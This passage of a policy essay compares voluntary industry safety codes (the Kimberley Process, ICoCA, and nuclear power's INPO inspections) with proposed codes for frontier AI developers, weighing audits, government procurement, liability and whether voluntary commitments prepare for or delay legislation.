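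The subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement, and friendly public replies to an essay are fairly weak evidence of one. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about the next meeting.

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty. His essay asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

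The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman is probably right that developers can publish test results, hire auditors and discuss safety methods under existing law. Amodei's request matters for the harder step of agreeing on limits with rivals and acting against a company that exceeds them. The Kimberley governments needed a waiver from trade rules for much the same reason.

Critics distrust the request because of who is making it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's wish for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. A leader could well gain from an agreement that kept every company in its current position. This is a good argument against letting the companies write the terms,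 but it also applies to any safety rule that a leading company supports. An exemption could require a government official to attend meetings and the minutes to be published, and it could expire after a year or two.

The White House Accord, signed eleven days after the lawsuit, avoids the problem because each company checks only itself. Customers don't need a waiver, because a hospital group that decides on its own to buy only from developers with a published outside audit has made no agreement with a competitor. The same is true of a government that puts this condition in its tenders.

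## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

The private security, mining and diamond industries differ from AI in how many companies they have, how visible their failures are, who gets hurt and what governments want. Each difference affects how likely a voluntary code is to work, so a contract clause that works for embassy guards may not work for AI developers.

### The number of companies

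Six companies signed the White House Accord and twenty signed commitments in Seoul. ICoCA had 189 member companies in April 2026, and most of the private security industry had not joined. A code is more likely to work for AI because there are so few frontier developers. One team of examiners could visit all of them several times a year, and everyone would notice if one refused.

Each company that stays out also matters more when the group is small. Kimberley's trade limits hurt outsiders because nearly every country in the diamond trade had joined. DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Accord, and the companies that did sign can cite that as a reason to relax their own commitments. The small number of companies helps explain why independent auditors are scarce.

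### Whether an outsider can see a breach

A code is less likely to work for AI because violations are easier to hide. A guard who shoots someone usually leaves a body and witnesses, but an AI developer could skip a test, secure its model weights poorly or run an unsafe model inside the company without anyone outside knowing. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

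Some breaches are easy to see, since anyone can notice a missing safety report or test a model that is on sale. Developers also keep far better records than a guard company does, including logs of what their AI agents did. An auditor with access to those records could check a developer's conduct more thoroughly than ICoCA can check a checkpoint in Iraq. But the auditor would still have to decide what counts as safe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the results of a drug trial or the airworthiness of a plane.

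### Whether anyone can complain

Some people harmed by AI could complain, much as a beaten farmer can, once somebody told them about the harm. But safety frameworks are mostly about catastrophes that have not happened, so there are no victims yet to file complaints. A code for AI therefore has to depend less on complaints and more on employees who see a danger early.

The older codes also owed much of their political support to particular victims, such as the demonstrators at Umuechem and the people killed in Nisour Square. Most Americans worry about AI, according to polls, but no single community has as strong a reason to keep campaigning when the risk is spread across everyone.

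### How fast the activity changes

People dig diamonds from riverbeds much as they did in 2003, so Kimberley's controls still fit the trade. SGA Security's certificate lasts three years, which is reasonable for a guard company, but an AI developer would go through several generations of models in that time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* makes the same point about audits before release, which have to keep up with a "moving target".

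The rapid pace of change in AI is a problem for laws too. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues that voluntary standards bodies can respond faster than legislatures, draw on more expertise and work across borders. The paper is probably right about speed, but companies can also loosen voluntary rules quickly, as has happened with several safety frameworks. Rapid change therefore makes a voluntary code less likely to work, but it also gives legislators a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes.

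### What one failure can cost

A private security code that halved the number of wrongful shootings would be a clear success, but halving the chance of an AI catastrophe might still leave more risk than anyone should accept. It would also be very hard to tell whether an AI code had reduced the risk by that much.

Suppose a code cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe then rises from 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) to 95.1% (0.995¹⁰). Because that outcome is almost as likely either way, it would provide very little evidence about whether the code worked. Economists could estimate Kimberley's effect only because there were enough battles to count.

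High stakes give companies a shared interest in preventing a disaster, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. The commentator Reddy explains that in nuclear power, once the possible damages exceeded a company's assets, spending more on safety no longer lowered its own expected loss. A developer worth $10 billion would lose $10 billion whether an accident caused $50 billion or $500 billion in damage, so it would have no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that reduced the damage from the larger amount to the smaller. The size of the possible harm therefore makes developers more likely to want a code, but it also makes a voluntary code less likely to be enough.

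### Governments as buyers, rivals and owners

Governments buy both guards and AI, and a code is more likely to work if they require it in their contracts. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares seven American security regimes and outlines four ways to protect frontier models from theft and misuse. It rates a condition on government purchases "medium" for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. Industry-run certification gets "medium-low" on both, while a legal mandate gets "high" on both but would burden companies most. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. A developer with many millions of ordinary customers can also do without a federal contract more easily than a company that guards embassies can.

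Governments are also rivals in AI, which makes a code less likely to work. The US government gave China no advantage when it required embassy guards to follow the Code. But it may well believe that slowing an American AI developer would help a Chinese one, and a government that fears falling behind will hesitate to punish its own companies.

Government ownership would make matters worse. The governments of Botswana and Russia hold large stakes in their countries' diamond producers, so they profit from the trade they help oversee. Private investors own most of the leading American AI developers, but the Technology Innovation Institute, which signed the Seoul commitments, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. A state that owned a frontier developer would be supervising itself, much as Zimbabwe was at Marange.

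### Why four schemes cannot separate audits from trade limits

Four schemes can support only modest conclusions about design, even where the industries are alike. The table covers only two features and the evidence on harm.

| Scheme | Outside audits of members | Ban on trade with outsiders | Evidence that harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | No | Yes | Fairly strong |
| International Code (ICoCA) | Yes | No | Nobody has measured it |
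| Voluntary Principles | No | No | Weak and mixed |
| Montreux Document | No | No | Weak |

The lack of evidence on ICoCA's effects is a gap in the research and doesn't show that its audits failed, so these cases can't establish that trade limits work and audits don't. To separate the effects of audits and trade limits, a researcher would need to compare schemes with audits alone, trade limits alone, both and neither, and measure the same harm in each. No scheme here has both, and battles over diamond fields are not comparable with shootings by guards.

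Kimberley is also the only one of the four that nearly always requires new national laws, and the only one that covers an object customs officers can seize. Either difference could explain the fall in fighting. With four cases and more than four differences between them, several explanations will always fit. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by changing the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants within one scheme.

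Researchers can't easily solve the problem by adding cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found few attempts by an industry or profession to control dangerous technologies, partly because governments developed many of those technologies themselves.

### How American nuclear plants inspect one another

Nuclear power is the best counter-example to pessimism about voluntary codes. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. INPO gives NGOs no role in its governance and keeps its findings on individual plants secret, so it lacks much of what critics want from a code.

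The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill nevertheless recommended it as a model for the oil industry. A chapter of its 2011 report, *Changing Business as Usual*, describes how INPO worked at the time:

1. A team of about 20 spends two weeks studying data from the plant. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection.
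2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. Among other things, it watches operators handle simulated emergencies.
3. The inspectors write their report over the next week or two. The plant must set out how it will fix each problem, and it receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 means a shutdown, and by 2011 no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

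At the dinner that follows, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a grade of 1. One former nuclear executive compared that grade to an Academy Award.

INPO still grades plants from 1 to 5 and visits them about every two years, though some visits now need only a small team if the plant is doing well. This is according to a part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, that INPO wrote itself. INPO has a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, and it expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. ICoCA had about ten employees, though it had many more companies to watch.

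An insurer and a regulator give the grades financial and legal force. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly, sees INPO's reports and charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and by 2011 none had tried. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects plants separately and can close them. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and failed to report it, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

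Fixing the problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, took both INPO and the regulator. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. They followed up with letters and more inspections, but the company's response did not satisfy them. The oil-spill commission says these concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, at least three years after the first reports. Pressure from other utilities was evidently not enough until the regulator closed the plant.

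### Whether INPO made plants safer

American nuclear plants have become safer since 1979. The oil-spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and said radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that just under 70% of stations were in the category that needs least attention. INPO wants 90% there by 2030. But the improvement has not been entirely steady, and in 2024 INPO had to investigate a worrying trend in emergency shutdowns.

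It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. NEI, the industry's trade association, credits several things in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), including the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. INPO's complete membership is a sign of its strength, but it also leaves no group of non-members to compare with members. The utilities had kept up their membership continuously, according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from 2007, whereas ICoCA loses about 7% of its companies a year.

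The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently, and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Jack Devanney, a critic of the cost of nuclear regulation, thinks INPO is too strict. He calls it a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, and says that nothing forces it to weigh safety against cost. Both criticisms are plausible, because large utilities could tolerate a lenient inspector and still welcome paperwork that burdens new competitors.

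### What aviation and nuclear power suggest for AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. They conclude that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because these initiatives use the companies' own expertise and resources. Five of their recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators.

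Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which voluntary initiatives had been important to improving safety, so their work is good evidence that such initiatives can succeed, but it cannot show how often they do. Both industries also have powerful regulators. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes binding rules and takes part in the voluntary work. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* describes the agency's role in a shared system for analysing safety data and in regular forums with airlines. In AviationPros' *FAA and Industry Move Forward on US Air Carrier Training*, the agency credits a voluntary safety team, along with new aircraft and regulations, with reducing the risk of fatal accidents. As with INPO, nobody has separated the effect of the voluntary code from the effect of the law behind it.

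AI developers have few of the things that make INPO's grades matter.

| What supports INPO | Nuclear plants in the US | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared reputation | An accident at one plant threatens all of them | Partly; a failure may bring rules for all, or customers for rivals |
| Inspectors on loan from rivals | Yes | No |
| Grades that rival chief executives see | Yes | No common grades |
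| An insurer that charges more for bad grades | Yes | No; some insurers exclude AI claims |
| A regulator that can stop operations | NRC | In the EU, the Commission can restrict a model; no US equivalent |

Outsiders such as Stelling and colleagues have begun to grade developers, but only on what the companies publish. An INPO-style grade would require on-site inspections.

Rivalry makes this difficult. When utilities founded INPO, most did not compete with one another for customers, and they used a small number of well-known reactor designs. The oil-spill commission warned that an INPO for oil would be harder to create because oil companies were more varied, had technical secrets to protect and feared antitrust claims. AI developers resemble oil companies more than utilities in all these respects. The commission also insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute,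 the industry's lobby group, but the Institute set up its own safety centre in 2011.

INPO now faces a similar problem. Place told Gallier that companies designing new reactors want to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements so it can talk to them. It has had little contact with some of them, especially those planning very small reactors. If INPO can recruit these companies, frontier AI developers will have a more relevant example than the utilities of 1979.

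Sharing information about failures would be an easier start. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, acknowledges in an issue brief that the field is at an early stage of building channels for this and can learn from aviation and nuclear energy. Researchers have also proposed modelling an AI regulator and liability rules on those for nuclear power, according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Companies could begin reporting incidents to one another within a month, but only governments can create a regulator or change liability law.

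### Do voluntary codes prepare for law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a trial run for legislation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit of February 2025, the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write before anyone has tried them. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, and regulators later built on them. A widely followed promise can also have legal effects before any new law passes, since courts often judge negligence by what other companies in the industry do. Mueller and Yoo add that it is unfair to compare voluntary standards with a perfect law, because legislators write real laws with limited knowledge and time.

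Wildeford also argues against waiting. Careless rivals put pressure on a company to break its promises, and AI may also change too fast to follow aviation's slow route from habit to law. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed there in 1911 and killed 78 people, but the first AI disaster may be so large that there is no chance to learn from it.

The oil-spill commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes that took the place of regulation. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The other is coal ash, the toxic waste from burning coal. Electric utilities opposed binding rules and offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on imposing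 them. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

The Tennessee Valley Authority owned that dam and also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. Its reactors had inspectors from other utilities, an insurer and a federal regulator, while its coal ash had far less oversight. One owner is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that who oversees a particular activity matters more than a company's general attitude to safety.

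The same voluntary code can delay binding rules and prepare an industry for them. In late 1982 Congress passed a statute directing the NRC to set training requirements for nuclear plant staff. The NRC instead issued a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993 and let plants use INPO's accreditation to comply. The voluntary programme had helped to delay the rules for about ten years, but a working system was already in place when they came.

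Something similar has happened with AI in California. The governor vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53, which passed a year later, mostly holds developers to the kind of framework several had already published. The voluntary frameworks clearly made that law easier to write and to pass. They probably also made it weaker, because the state adopted their practice of letting each company decide how much risk is too much.

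It is harder to show that a code prevented a law that would otherwise have passed. The United States and Britain opposed a UN convention on private security companies before the International Code existed, so the convention would probably have stalled without it. The same may be true of federal AI law, since an administration that dislikes regulation might have done nothing even without an Accord. But the nuclear training rules came because Congress had given the regulator an order that a court could enforce, whereas the 2023 White House commitments set no date for regulation to replace them.
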